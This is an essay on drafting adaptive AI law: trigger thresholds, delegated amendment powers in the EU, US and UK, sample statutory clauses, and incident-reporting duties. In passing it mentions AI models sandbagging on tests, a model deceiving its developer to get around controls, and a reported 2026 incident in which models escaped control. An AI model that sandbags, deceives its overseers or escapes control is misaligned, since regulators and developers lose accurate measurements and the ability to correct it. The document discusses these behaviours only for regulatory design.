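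Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good results, and the compute used while the model runs have both become more important relative to pre-training. The American state laws explicitly count reinforcement learning in their definitions and leave out only the compute used after training, though a customer can increase that compute without the developer's involvement.

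The definitions are less clear about models that other companies have trained. Suppose a firm downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The laws count the original run and later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A regulator could argue that the firm now has a frontier model, and the firm could reply that it did almost none of the training. Drafters should add a sentence to settle this. They could also address distillation by adding the larger model's compute to that of the smaller model distilled from it.

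Compute is also harder to verify from outside, which is one of California's criteria, than one might expect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them or to find undisclosed training runs. Ansari still regards compute thresholds as a useful first filter, which seems right because few companies can train with 10^26 operations.

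### Measured capability

A capability trigger starts a duty when a model can do something specified, such as break into a well-defended network. It tracks danger much more closely than compute does, and it doesn't go out of date in the same way, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous however little compute it took to train. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds in their safety frameworks, as the MAIAM article describes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds and publish how they assess them.

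A legislature that wanted to set the threshold itself would need a reliable number. One candidate is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider them robust.

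Suppose a statute imposed stricter duties on any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, roughly a working week. Of the three time-horizon values for GPT-5.6 Sol, one is well below that threshold and two are far above it. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would represent about a year and a half of progress, so the choice of value could matter more than several generations of models.

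A law that imposes stricter duties on models with high test scores would give companies a reason to seek lower ones. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, rather than the 62.7% it scored under ARC Prize's common setup, because customers like capable models. If a high score had triggered audits, OpenAI would have had good reason to argue that only the common setup was fair. A company under such a law might also stop developing tools that improve its scores in public tests, keep such tools for internal use, or train a model to do badly on the listed questions. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and it is difficult to detect from outside.

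A drafter can reduce these problems by specifying who runs the test, which tools the model may use, and which result counts if there are several. The tester should normally use the best tools the developer has, since users and people who steal the model may eventually have them too. These details make the clause more certain but also tie it to one test, on which models may soon get perfect scores. The list of tests should therefore go in a schedule that is easier to amend than the statute itself.

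Capability triggers also tend to come late. Developers can test a model at intervals during training, but nobody can measure what it can do before it exists. A developer therefore can't know before training starts whether the duty will apply, and being able to know this is the first item on California's checklist.

### Revenue, spending and users

Revenue is easy to verify because accountants already check it, and using it as a threshold protects small firms from duties they can't afford. But it is a very poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product on sale has no revenue, so under the American laws it isn't a "large" developer even if it has trained the most capable model in the world. Those laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes large only in January 2028. In the Illinois Senate's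 text, the first audit duty comes 90 days later.

Splitting a company does little to keep it under the revenue threshold, since affiliates' revenue counts too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft of June 2026 would apply a revenue threshold even to ordinary "frontier developers", which the state laws cover whatever their income. A small laboratory below the threshold would then have no duties at all.

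A threshold based on spending would bring that laboratory within the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose $1 billion a year in research spending, which would cover a company before it sells anything or finishes a model. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from SB 315, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "or" at a compute cost above $100 million, so a developer would have to stay below both limits to avoid the definition. The National Law Review's account of New York's law uses "and" instead, which would mean that staying below either limit is enough.

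A spending threshold also weakens over time, as a compute threshold does. If the price of an operation falls by 30% a year, $100 million buys about twice as much training after two years. A model that would have cost just over $100 million to train at the start would then fall outside the law, even though its capabilities are the same.

A trigger based on users measures how many people a failure could reach. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the AI Act, the number of users is one criterion for designating a model, and a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. User-based triggers make sense for harms that depend on scale, such as a biased assistant giving the same bad advice to millions of people.

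A threshold based on user numbers suits general systems less well. A developer's only registered customer may be a phone company that puts the model in 20 million handsets. A single user may run a thousand agents, and a model that a laboratory uses only internally has no outside users. User numbers also rise only after release, when the product is already hard to withdraw.

### Incidents and economic effects

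An incident is strong evidence of danger, but that evidence comes late unless the definition includes near misses. SB 53 and its two successors define four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of a model and loss of control over it, count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term covering events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, doesn't require harm, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

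The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have met SB 53's definitions if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's models did escape control, but SB 53 counts loss of control only when it causes death or injury. It is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. An incident trigger copied from SB 53 might therefore not have switched on stricter duties, even after such a clear warning.

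*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act bill, counts three kinds of incident in the bill's definition that require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), deception of the developer, and loss of control. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, also provides for a tier of "very large" developers, whose safety practices a licensed outside body must assess. A drafter could combine these ideas so that a single loss of control moves a smaller developer into the tier that requires outside assessment.

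If discovering an incident triggers stricter duties, developers have a reason to overlook incidents. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more escapes by its models than one that doesn't, and so would face stricter duties. Whistleblower protection helps, and so would a rule that keeps the stricter duties in place longer if someone else discovers the incident first.

Economic effects are less directly tied to any particular developer. Unemployment, wages and inequality are public statistics that a company can hardly falsify, but they arrive late and changes in them have many causes. If unemployment rises from 5% to 8% during a recession, economists may argue for years about how much of the increase came from AI. A clause can avoid that argument by referring to the unemployment rate alone, but it will then sometimes take effect for the wrong reason. This hardly matters for a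 measure such as extra unemployment benefit, since people who lost their jobs to a recession need the money too, but it matters a great deal for a ban on certain AI systems. Economic triggers therefore seem better suited to support for workers than to duties on developers.

### Designation by an authority

An authority that decides case by case can consider whatever the other triggers leave out, including computing power used at inference, combinations of small models, and evidence that nobody anticipated. The EU AI Act relies on this discretion to cover capable models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer can't design a model to avoid a decision that depends on all the circumstances, but it can withhold information from the authority.

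Designation has the same disadvantages as general standards. A developer can't be sure in advance whether the authority will designate its model, and the authority may be understaffed or reluctant to confront a powerful company. A drafter can limit the uncertainty by listing the criteria, requiring the authority to publish its reasons and giving the developer a right to reply. Designation works best as a supplement to a numerical trigger, because then most developers know whether the stricter duties apply to them and the authority only has to act in unusual cases.

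### Laws that wait for a condition

Skladany models his dormant laws on decision trees, and the branches can cover much more than jobs. One branch would restrict children's access to AI if research showed that it harmed their education, while another would increase school spending on AI if it helped them learn. Branches can divide further, so a law could require greater accuracy from AI that helps diagnose patients than from AI that suggests ideas to medical researchers.

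Skladany also proposes sliding scales, on which a duty grows with a measurement instead of starting all at once. For example, taxes on the wealthy could rise with income inequality. For AI models, he suggests limiting training data about weaknesses in human judgement, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, so that a model can't learn to exploit them. The limits could tighten as models improve, or become a complete ban once a model reaches a set benchmark. A sliding scale gives developers less reason to stop just below a threshold. It also makes measurement errors less serious, because a small error changes the duty only slightly.

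The scheme depends on somebody certifying that a condition is met. A minister may hesitate to announce that AI is harming children if the government has just invested in AI for schools. An independent panel is further from politics, though OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have dropped their AGI panel within months of choosing it. An official statistic needs no panel, but few statistics measure what legislators care about. A law could instead start the measures on a fixed date unless an agency certifies, with published evidence, that the condition has not been met. Delay would then no longer help those who want to avoid the duties.

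Because the events that dormant laws anticipate are rare, even a fairly accurate test can give more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous ability has arrived in a given year. A test detects it 90% of the time and gives a false alarm in 10% of the years in which the ability hasn't arrived. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is then 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two alarms in three are false.

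Requiring a positive result on a second, independent test changes the figures to about 4.1% for correct alarms and 1% for false ones, so four alarms in five are correct. But the two tests together miss the dangerous ability 19% of the time instead of 10%. If both tests share a flaw, such as questions that appeared in the training data, the second adds little. A legislature can use a sensitive trigger if the duty it starts is cheap and reversible, such as an extra inspection, but needs a more reliable one for a ban.

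The last objection is that a legislature shouldn't bind its successors. A dormant law passed in 2027 might impose new taxes in 2033, when most of its supporters have left office and voters have other priorities. The objection is legally weak because a later legislature can usually repeal an ordinary statute, and Skladany notes that legislators could always change these laws. But it has some practical force, because repeal needs a majority while a dormant law takes effect without another vote.

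The opposite worry, that legislatures will repeal the duties before they apply, seems at least as serious. Companies will lobby hardest for repeal just before the condition is met, when they can see exactly what it will cost them. Colorado and the EU both changed or postponed duties before they applied to anyone. Developers may reasonably expect the legislature to change its mind, which weakens the certainty Skladany promises them. The branches most likely to survive are those that also benefit people with influence, such as workers who expect extra unemployment benefit.

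### A sample trigger clause

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some defend them, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The paper suggests studying thresholds that combine compute with test results. The invented clause below combines the two. It assumes that the statute defines an "approved tester" and lists the tests in a schedule.

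> **Developers with additional duties**
>
> (1) The duties in Part 3 apply to a developer from the day on which:
>
> (a) it starts training a general-purpose AI model for which it plans to use more than 10^26 operations; or
>
> (b) an approved tester finds that one of its general-purpose AI models has reached the level set for any test in Schedule 1.
>
> (2) A developer that uses more than 10^24 operations to train a general-purpose AI model must have an approved tester carry out the tests in Schedule 1 before it releases the model or uses it widely inside the company. The tester must use the best tools and settings available to the developer.
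>
> (3) If valid methods of analysis give different results, the highest result counts unless the developer shows that it is wrong.
>
> (4) When counting operations, a developer must include all training of the model, and of any other model that it has fine-tuned, expanded or distilled to make this one.
>
> (5) The regulator may apply the duties in Part 3 to the developer of any other AI model if the evidence shows that the model poses a comparable danger. The regulator must publish its reasons and give the developer 14 days to reply. The decision lapses after one year unless the regulator renews it.

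With the compute threshold in (1)(a), the largest developers know before training that the duties will apply. The lower threshold in (2) only triggers testing, so if it covers too many models, their developers face a round of testing and not the full set of duties. A developer whose model reaches a dangerous ability with 3 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold in (1)(a) but is covered by (1)(b).

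If Schedule 1 contained a 40-hour time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would meet it unless OpenAI showed that both higher values were wrong. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on a puzzle test would count because of the rule on tools. A program that only designs toxins isn't a general-purpose model, so the regulator would have to use clause (5). The regulator would also have to use it for a hundred small models that are dangerous only together. The clause is weakest in that case, because a regulator would first have to find out that somebody had combined the models. At *g* = 16, after about 20 months, the lower number would also let through an ability that first appeared at 10^26, so it needs more frequent attention than the higher one.

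## Deciding who may change the law, and how far

The numbers in the sample clause will need changing every year or two, and few legislatures will find the time to do it. They can let somebody else make the changes, such as a minister, an agency or, in the EU, the Commission. How much of a law they can let others change depends first on the constitution.

### What constitutions allow

In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, sets the limit. It lets the Commission adopt acts that change "certain non-essential elements" of a law, as quoted by Verfassungsblog. Only the Parliament and the Council may change essential elements, and they must state the aims, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate.

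The Treaty doesn't define "essential". The EU's Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Council* (2012) that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. The case concerned rules that let border guards stop, search and detain people at sea, which the court annulled partly because they interfered with fundamental rights. By that test, a ban on a use of AI is almost certainly essential, but the number in a compute threshold probably isn't, although changing it decides whether some companies have any duties.

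The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the non-delegation doctrine Congress may not give that power away. In practice, the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate authority to an agency as long as Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge by 6 votes to 3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

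American drafters have more reason to worry about how courts read an agency's powers. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency can no longer count on stretching a term such as "frontier model" to cover a new kind of system. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly leave a decision to an agency. A sentence such as "The agency may change the number in section 3 by regulation" is therefore much safer than a vague definition that the drafter hopes the agency will reinterpret.

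Congress also can't let a single chamber cancel a decision that a statute has left to the executive, as the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). To stop a regulation, Congress has to pass another law, which the president can veto.

Britain has no such limits, because Parliament can pass any law it likes. An Act can include a "Henry VIII clause", which lets ministers amend Acts of Parliament by statutory instrument. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses normally have to approve the instrument. Under the negative procedure, it stands unless one of them rejects it, usually within 40 days. Members can almost never amend an instrument, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. Courts interpret unclear Henry VIII clauses narrowly, as the UK Supreme Court did in 2016 when it stopped a minister from using one to impose a residence test for legal aid. But a clearly worded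 AI bill could let a minister change almost anything, including what the law forbids, so Parliament would have to write any limits into the bill.

### What the Commission can change in the AI Act

Ten articles of the AI Act let the Commission adopt delegated acts. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 added two of these powers, in Articles 2 and 30.

| What the Commission can change | Article | Main limit |
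|---|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list | 7 | Only within eight areas, and only at comparable risk |
| Exemptions for listed systems that pose little risk | 6 | Must not lower the overall level of protection |
| How high-risk systems are checked, and by whom | 43 | Must consider whether enough testing bodies exist before requiring outside checks |
| Technical documents and declarations for high-risk systems | 11, 47 | Must reflect technical progress |
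| The compute threshold for systemic risk | 51 | Must reflect the state of the art |
| Criteria for designating other models | 52 | May specify and update the criteria |
| Documents that model providers must keep | 53 | Must reflect technological change |
| Duties that overlap with product-safety law | 2 | Only where the other law protects people at least as well |
| Types of AI for which testing bodies can get approval | 30 | Must reflect technical progress or new evidence |

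The high-risk list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under each area, the Act lists particular uses, such as exam scoring under education. The Commission can add or change a use only if it falls within one of these areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), novelty and public concern are not enough without a demonstrable risk of that size.

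The Commission can also remove uses from the list under Article 7(3), if a use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, mistakenly writes that Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses but not remove them. Schrepel may still be right that the list will mostly grow, because the second condition is strict. Lifting duties from a use that still carries some risk may lower protection a little.

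The eight areas are a stricter limit. The list names neither software that picks tenants for landlords nor chatbots that teenagers use as companions. The Commission could probably add the tenant software, because housing is arguably an essential service. But no area obviously fits the companion chatbot, so only the Parliament and the Council could make it high-risk, however much harm it did.

Cabral (2025), in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, regards this as the procedure's main defect, because an ordinary amendment is slow and could reopen the whole Act to negotiation. He would have preferred a test that each provider uses to assess and classify the risk of its own system. Systems on today's list would count as high-risk unless the provider proved otherwise. Cabral thinks the test would also give firms more certainty, because a company that needs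 years to develop a product could run it at the start but can't predict what legislators will have added to a list by the time it finishes.

The test would suit general systems better than a list because it doesn't depend on areas of life. But companies would classify their own products, and they benefit from a low rating. Cabral replies that the presumption for listed uses would preserve today's level of protection. That is true for listed uses, but the test is meant for unlisted ones, where only later enforcement would correct a company that rated its product too low.

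In May 2023, the European Parliament proposed a different solution, letting the Commission change the areas as well as the uses. That would have let the Commission act on the companion chatbot. A court might have struck the power down, because choosing which parts of life should carry the Act's heaviest duties looks like a political decision.

The Commission has much more freedom to change the compute threshold, which it can raise or lower as far as the state of the art justifies, with no numerical bound. California leaves such changes to its legislature.

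Some of the Commission's powers affect more than technical detail. Under the Act as it stands, makers of CV-sorting software will assess their own products. The Commission could, without a vote, require an outside body to assess them, which would make the duty considerably more expensive. The July 2026 amendment also took machinery out of the Act's direct duties. It requires the Commission instead to write AI requirements for manufacturers into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028, at a level of protection that the Parliament and the Council fixed.

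The new list of AI types for testing bodies has codes for text, images and generative AI, and another for emerging technologies that no other code covers, including AI agents. This last code is worth copying because it gives a new kind of system a place on the list before the Commission creates a code for it.

The Commission can't change the prohibitions or the core definitions, such as "AI system". The Parliament and the Council had to pass legislation to ban AI that makes intimate images without consent, and to narrow the definition of "safety component", which determines whether much of the AI inside products is high-risk.

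Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force. The Parliament needs a majority of all its 720 members to object, so being absent has the same effect as voting against the objection. The two institutions cannot amend the act. Either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time, but acts already in force stay valid. The older powers last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire.

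### How the fast instruments have performed

The table compares the AI Act's supposedly quick instruments with the regulation that amended it.

| Text | Due | State |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | One published by October 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | Still in preparation in May 2026 |
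| Amending regulation | Needed before August 2026 | Signed in July 2026 |

Full legislation was the quickest of the four. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council finished it in under eight months. The first technical standard took more than five times as long. This comparison makes legislation look faster than it is, because the amendment mainly moved dates, while the engineers writing the standard had to agree on how a company should run its quality management.

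The European Parliament's briefing of October 2026 adds that the other technical standards for high-risk systems were still in development, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. If the committees fail, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, but the amending regulation lists these as late too.

The Commission had wanted the Act's timetable to depend on these texts. Under its proposal, the duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other help were ready, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed date, so companies know when they have to comply and the Commission has no say over when the duties start.

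The code of practice, which independent experts drafted, did better. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. By August 2025, when the duties for models began, more than twenty companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

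A company that signs the code can cite it as evidence that it meets its duties, while one that doesn't must show that it meets the same duties in some other way. Before July 2026, the Commission could have given the code general validity throughout the EU by approving it in a binding act, but legislators removed that power on the grounds that a text with limited legal effect didn't need it. The code is now probably the easiest part of the system to update and the easiest for companies to decline.

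The Commission has also had to prioritize its work, and in February 2026 it postponed the criteria for systemic risk. Legislators removed its duty to write a binding template for the plans that providers use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

Schrepel, writing in The Regulatory Review, calls delegated acts slow and often politicised in practice. Even a smooth one would take nine months if the Commission needed six to prepare a new threshold and the Parliament and the Council used their three. By then, at the slowest of the earlier estimates of progress, developers would need less than half as much compute to reach the same ability.

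### Whether easy change destroys legal certainty

Suppose a firm spends three years and €4 million on tenant-selection software, partly because such software isn't on the high-risk list. In the third year, the Commission adds it. The firm now needs a risk management system, documentation of its training data and a conformity assessment, which its engineers could have planned for cheaply at the start. A more cautious competitor may never have begun developing such software. Larsson and colleagues criticised the Act's reliance on delegated acts for this kind of unpredictability.

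The article on Verfassungsblog dismisses this objection because the EU and its member states invest billions of euros in AI. That answer is weak because public money may encourage a firm to develop tenant software but doesn't help it find out what the law will require.

Schrepel argues that a law can change and still meet the EU Court of Justice's requirement that people can know precisely the extent of their obligations. If the law states when reviews take place, which measurements lead to a revision and who carries it out, firms can foresee changes and prepare for them. He adds that a law nobody updates creates uncertainty, because firms have to guess whether anyone will still enforce its obsolete rules.

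This reply works well where the law fixes a formula. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest known training run, a developer can estimate next year's threshold fairly closely. The reply works less well for the tenant software. The firm can see from Article 7 that its product is a candidate for the list, but it can't know whether the Commission will judge the risk comparable to that of credit scoring, so it knows that its duties may change but not what they will be.

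The firm may also have no time to adapt. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties began to apply, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. On its face, this exemption doesn't cover software that a firm first sells in 2029 and the Commission lists as high-risk in 2030. The Commission could include a transition period in its delegated act, but Article 7 doesn't require one. A drafter who accepts Schrepel's reply should therefore guarantee a minimum notice period, because a predictable procedure does little for a firm that has no time to prepare.

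The reply also depends on the procedure being predictable, and by Schrepel's own account it usually isn't. Six of the eight EU digital laws he studied let the Commission decide when a review is appropriate or necessary, without measurable conditions. The AI Act is better than most, but its duty to update the compute threshold "when necessary" also lacks a measurable condition. His argument therefore supports a kind of adaptive law that the EU has only partly written.

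### Capture, and one body with every key

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Powers to adapt a law make capture more attractive, because companies can get what they want from a few officials instead of a parliament. Newspapers will cover a vote on whether to regulate AI in hiring, but probably not a change to the conditions for an exemption in Article 6. The Commission also depends on companies for much of what it knows about their models.

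The risk is greater if one body holds most of the powers. Only the Commission can propose most EU laws. It also adopts delegated acts, requests technical standards, assesses codes of practice, writes guidelines and enforces model providers' duties. Since the July 2026 amendment, its AI Office is, with some exceptions, also the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A developer that sells an assistant based on its own model therefore answers to the body that sets the threshold for that model. One advantage is that the Commission can use what it learns from enforcement when it revises the law. But if it is short of staff or fears a trade dispute, no other body can act in its place.

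The Parliament and the Council can block an act that the Commission adopts, but they can't use that power when it adopts nothing. The veto was therefore no use to France and Germany, which wanted the Commission to raise the compute threshold.

Deadlines partly remedy inaction. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by missing a 2013 deadline for delegated acts setting criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission still didn't adopt the criteria until 2017, but the deadline gave the court something to enforce. A court would find it much harder to decide when a new compute threshold had become "necessary".

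Schrepel would let several bodies start a review, including any group of member states that represents at least 35% of the EU's population. The AI Act already has a board of national representatives that can recommend changes, but only the Commission can act on them. Starting a review is a modest power, and sharing it makes it harder for one body to ignore a problem.

It also gives companies more governments to lobby. France, Germany and Italy, which pressed for self-regulation of foundation models in 2023, have nearly half the EU's population, so they could have demanded a review at any time. This seems acceptable if a review leads only to a published decision with reasons, but it would be dangerous if every review had to change the law.

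### Sorting provisions into layers

A drafter can limit these risks by deciding who may change each provision. Schrepel suggests that a law list its own essential elements, and that liability and fundamental rights stay in the statute while secondary legislation adjusts technical thresholds. A third layer helps with changes that his two layers leave out because they are too political for a regulator and too frequent for a full statute.

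Only a new statute can change a *permanent* provision. If a provision is *changeable with a vote*, the regulator proposes new wording and the legislature accepts or rejects it, without reopening the rest of the law. If a provision is *changeable by the regulator*, the regulator changes it by publishing the new text and its reasons.

A provision should be permanent if changing it would decide whose interests the law protects or what people must never do. The regulator can make a change that depends on a fact a competent person can measure. Many changes involve both a decision of the first kind and a measurable fact, and those need a vote. The table applies these rules to the sample trigger clause from the previous section and to some provisions like those in the AI Act.

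| Provision | Who may change it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aims, prohibitions and the rights of people affected | Legislature, by statute | These are choices about values |
| Definition of a general-purpose AI model | Legislature, by statute | It determines who has duties at all |
| Areas in which AI uses can be high-risk | Legislature, by a vote on the regulator's proposal | New areas will appear, but regulating them is a political choice |
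| Uses within an area | Regulator | Risk is comparable with that of listed uses |
| 10^26 and 10^24 operations | Regulator within limits, and a vote beyond them | The right number is mostly a technical matter and changes quickly |
| Tests in Schedule 1 | Regulator, but a vote to drop an ability altogether | Tests wear out, while the dangers remain |
| Forms and reporting formats | Regulator | Mistakes are cheap to correct |

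The middle layer takes a different form in each legal system. Britain already has it in the affirmative procedure. In the United States it would need a new statute each time, though Congress could commit in advance to a quick vote without amendments, as it has done for trade agreements. The EU has no direct equivalent, since the Parliament and the Council can only object to a delegated act. The closest thing is a short regulation that amends a single annex, but even a narrow amendment can be slow. Cabral mentions one to the Cybersecurity Act that took more than a year and a half.

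That delay determines how much freedom the regulator needs to change the law's compute thresholds. If a vote takes 18 months and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5, before the legislature can respond. A regulator that may move the threshold up or down by a factor of ten can keep up with that change. If methods became 16 times as efficient each year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 64 in those 18 months, and the regulator would reach its limit in ten. The legislature would then have to either widen the limit, which would give the regulator more power, or vote faster.

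An invented clause for the same statute could read as follows:

> **Changing this Act**
>
> (1) Only another Act may change the aims, definitions and prohibitions in Part 1.
>
> (2) The regulator may change the numbers of operations that trigger duties. It needs the legislature's approval to set a number that is more than ten times, or less than a tenth of, the one the legislature last approved.
>
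> (3) The regulator may add tests to Schedule 1. It may remove a test only if another test covers the same ability or the legislature approves.
>
> (4) A change that gives anyone new duties takes effect no earlier than six months after the regulator publishes it.
>
> (5) If the scientific panel recommends a change, the regulator must make it within 90 days or publish its reasons for refusing.

Clause (2) limits what a captured regulator can give away, and clause (5) makes it harder for the regulator to do nothing unnoticed. Clause (4) gives firms the notice that Article 7 of the AI Act doesn't guarantee, but a new threshold can go out of date during the notice period. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls 16-fold a year, it falls to a quarter in six months, so the regulator would have to set the threshold for the day it takes effect. Even then, the notice period is too long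 for a sudden danger, which needs a separate emergency power.

The method can't fix a permanent layer that rests on a wrong idea of the technology. For example, almost any sorting would have put the 2021 draft's purpose-based categories in that layer. The permanent layer should therefore be short and describe the people and interests the law protects, with as little as possible about how AI products work.

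## Writing the monitoring and reporting duties

A regulator that is allowed to change a threshold every year still has to find out when the current one is wrong. It needs to know how AI systems behave once people use them, what new models can do, and whether the law is working. Different people hold these kinds of information, so a drafter should write a separate duty for each.

| What to watch | Who reports | To whom | In what form | How fast |
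|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | The maker, with figures from its customers | The authority for that field | A form with fixed fields | Within days of an incident, otherwise yearly |
| New models | The developer and independent testers | The AI regulator | Test results, with the settings used | Before release, and every few months for models used only inside the company |
| The law itself | The regulator | The legislature and the public | Published figures | Yearly |

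The laws in force are most detailed on systems in use and thinnest on their own effects.

### Systems in use

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life. The maker must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, examine how it interacts with other AI systems. Much of the data comes from customers, so Article 26 requires an employer or hospital that uses the system to watch how it works, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the maker about risks and serious incidents.

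The main reason to put this duty on the maker is that bias too small to detect at one employer can be clear across many. Suppose CV-sorting software passes 20% of men and 17% of women who are equally qualified. At an employer with 40 applicants of each sex, chance typically shifts that gap by about nine percentage points, so the employer couldn't detect the bias. Across 300 such employers, chance shifts the gap by only about half a point, so the maker could easily detect it.

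That works only if employers pass on their figures. Article 72 refers to data that customers "may" provide, so an employer can probably withhold the figures if collecting them is tedious or it fears what they would show. A drafter could require each customer to tell the maker every year how many people the system accepted and rejected, by sex and age group. These counts reveal little about any one applicant, except at very small employers, which could send theirs in combined batches.

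### Incident reports and their deadlines

The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, defined as malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague, and the Commission's draft guidance reads them broadly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes an example in which a wrong medical analysis counts as a serious incident even if the patient comes to harm only after a doctor has acted on it.

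*Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, sets the procedure for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems. The maker must report to the market surveillance authority (the national product inspector) of the country where the incident happened. The report is due as soon as the maker establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case by a fixed deadline. The first report may be incomplete. The maker must then investigate, but may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. The inspector has seven days to take measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

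Article 55 separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the code of practice does for companies that have signed its safety chapter.

| Source of the duty | What the company reports | Deadline | The clock starts when |
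|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | The maker or, "where applicable", its customer becomes aware |
| | A death | 10 days | The same |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | The same |
| AI Act, Article 55 (systemic-risk models) | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU code of practice (systemic-risk models) | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company learns that its model was involved |
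| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| | A death | 10 days | The same |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |

Illinois will have a similar duty from January 2027.

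The words "where applicable" could make it unclear whose knowledge of a serious incident starts the 15-day reporting period. If a hospital notices an incident on 1 March but tells the maker only on 12 March, the maker has 15 days to report it if the period starts when the maker finds out, and four if it started when the hospital did. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it probably binds nobody until the high-risk categories start to apply in December 2027.

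A different problem arises when several systems cause harm together. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft guidance and form for assuming a single system and a single failure. Suppose thousands of shopping assistants act on the same rumour of a medicine shortage and each order three months' supply. Pharmacies run out, yet no assistant has malfunctioned and no maker has an obvious incident to report. An authority could spot the pattern only by collecting reports of small anomalies from many makers.

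### What new models can do

Unlike incident reports, information about a model's abilities can reach regulators before a failure. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. California's SB 53 has a duty better suited to models that developers use only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

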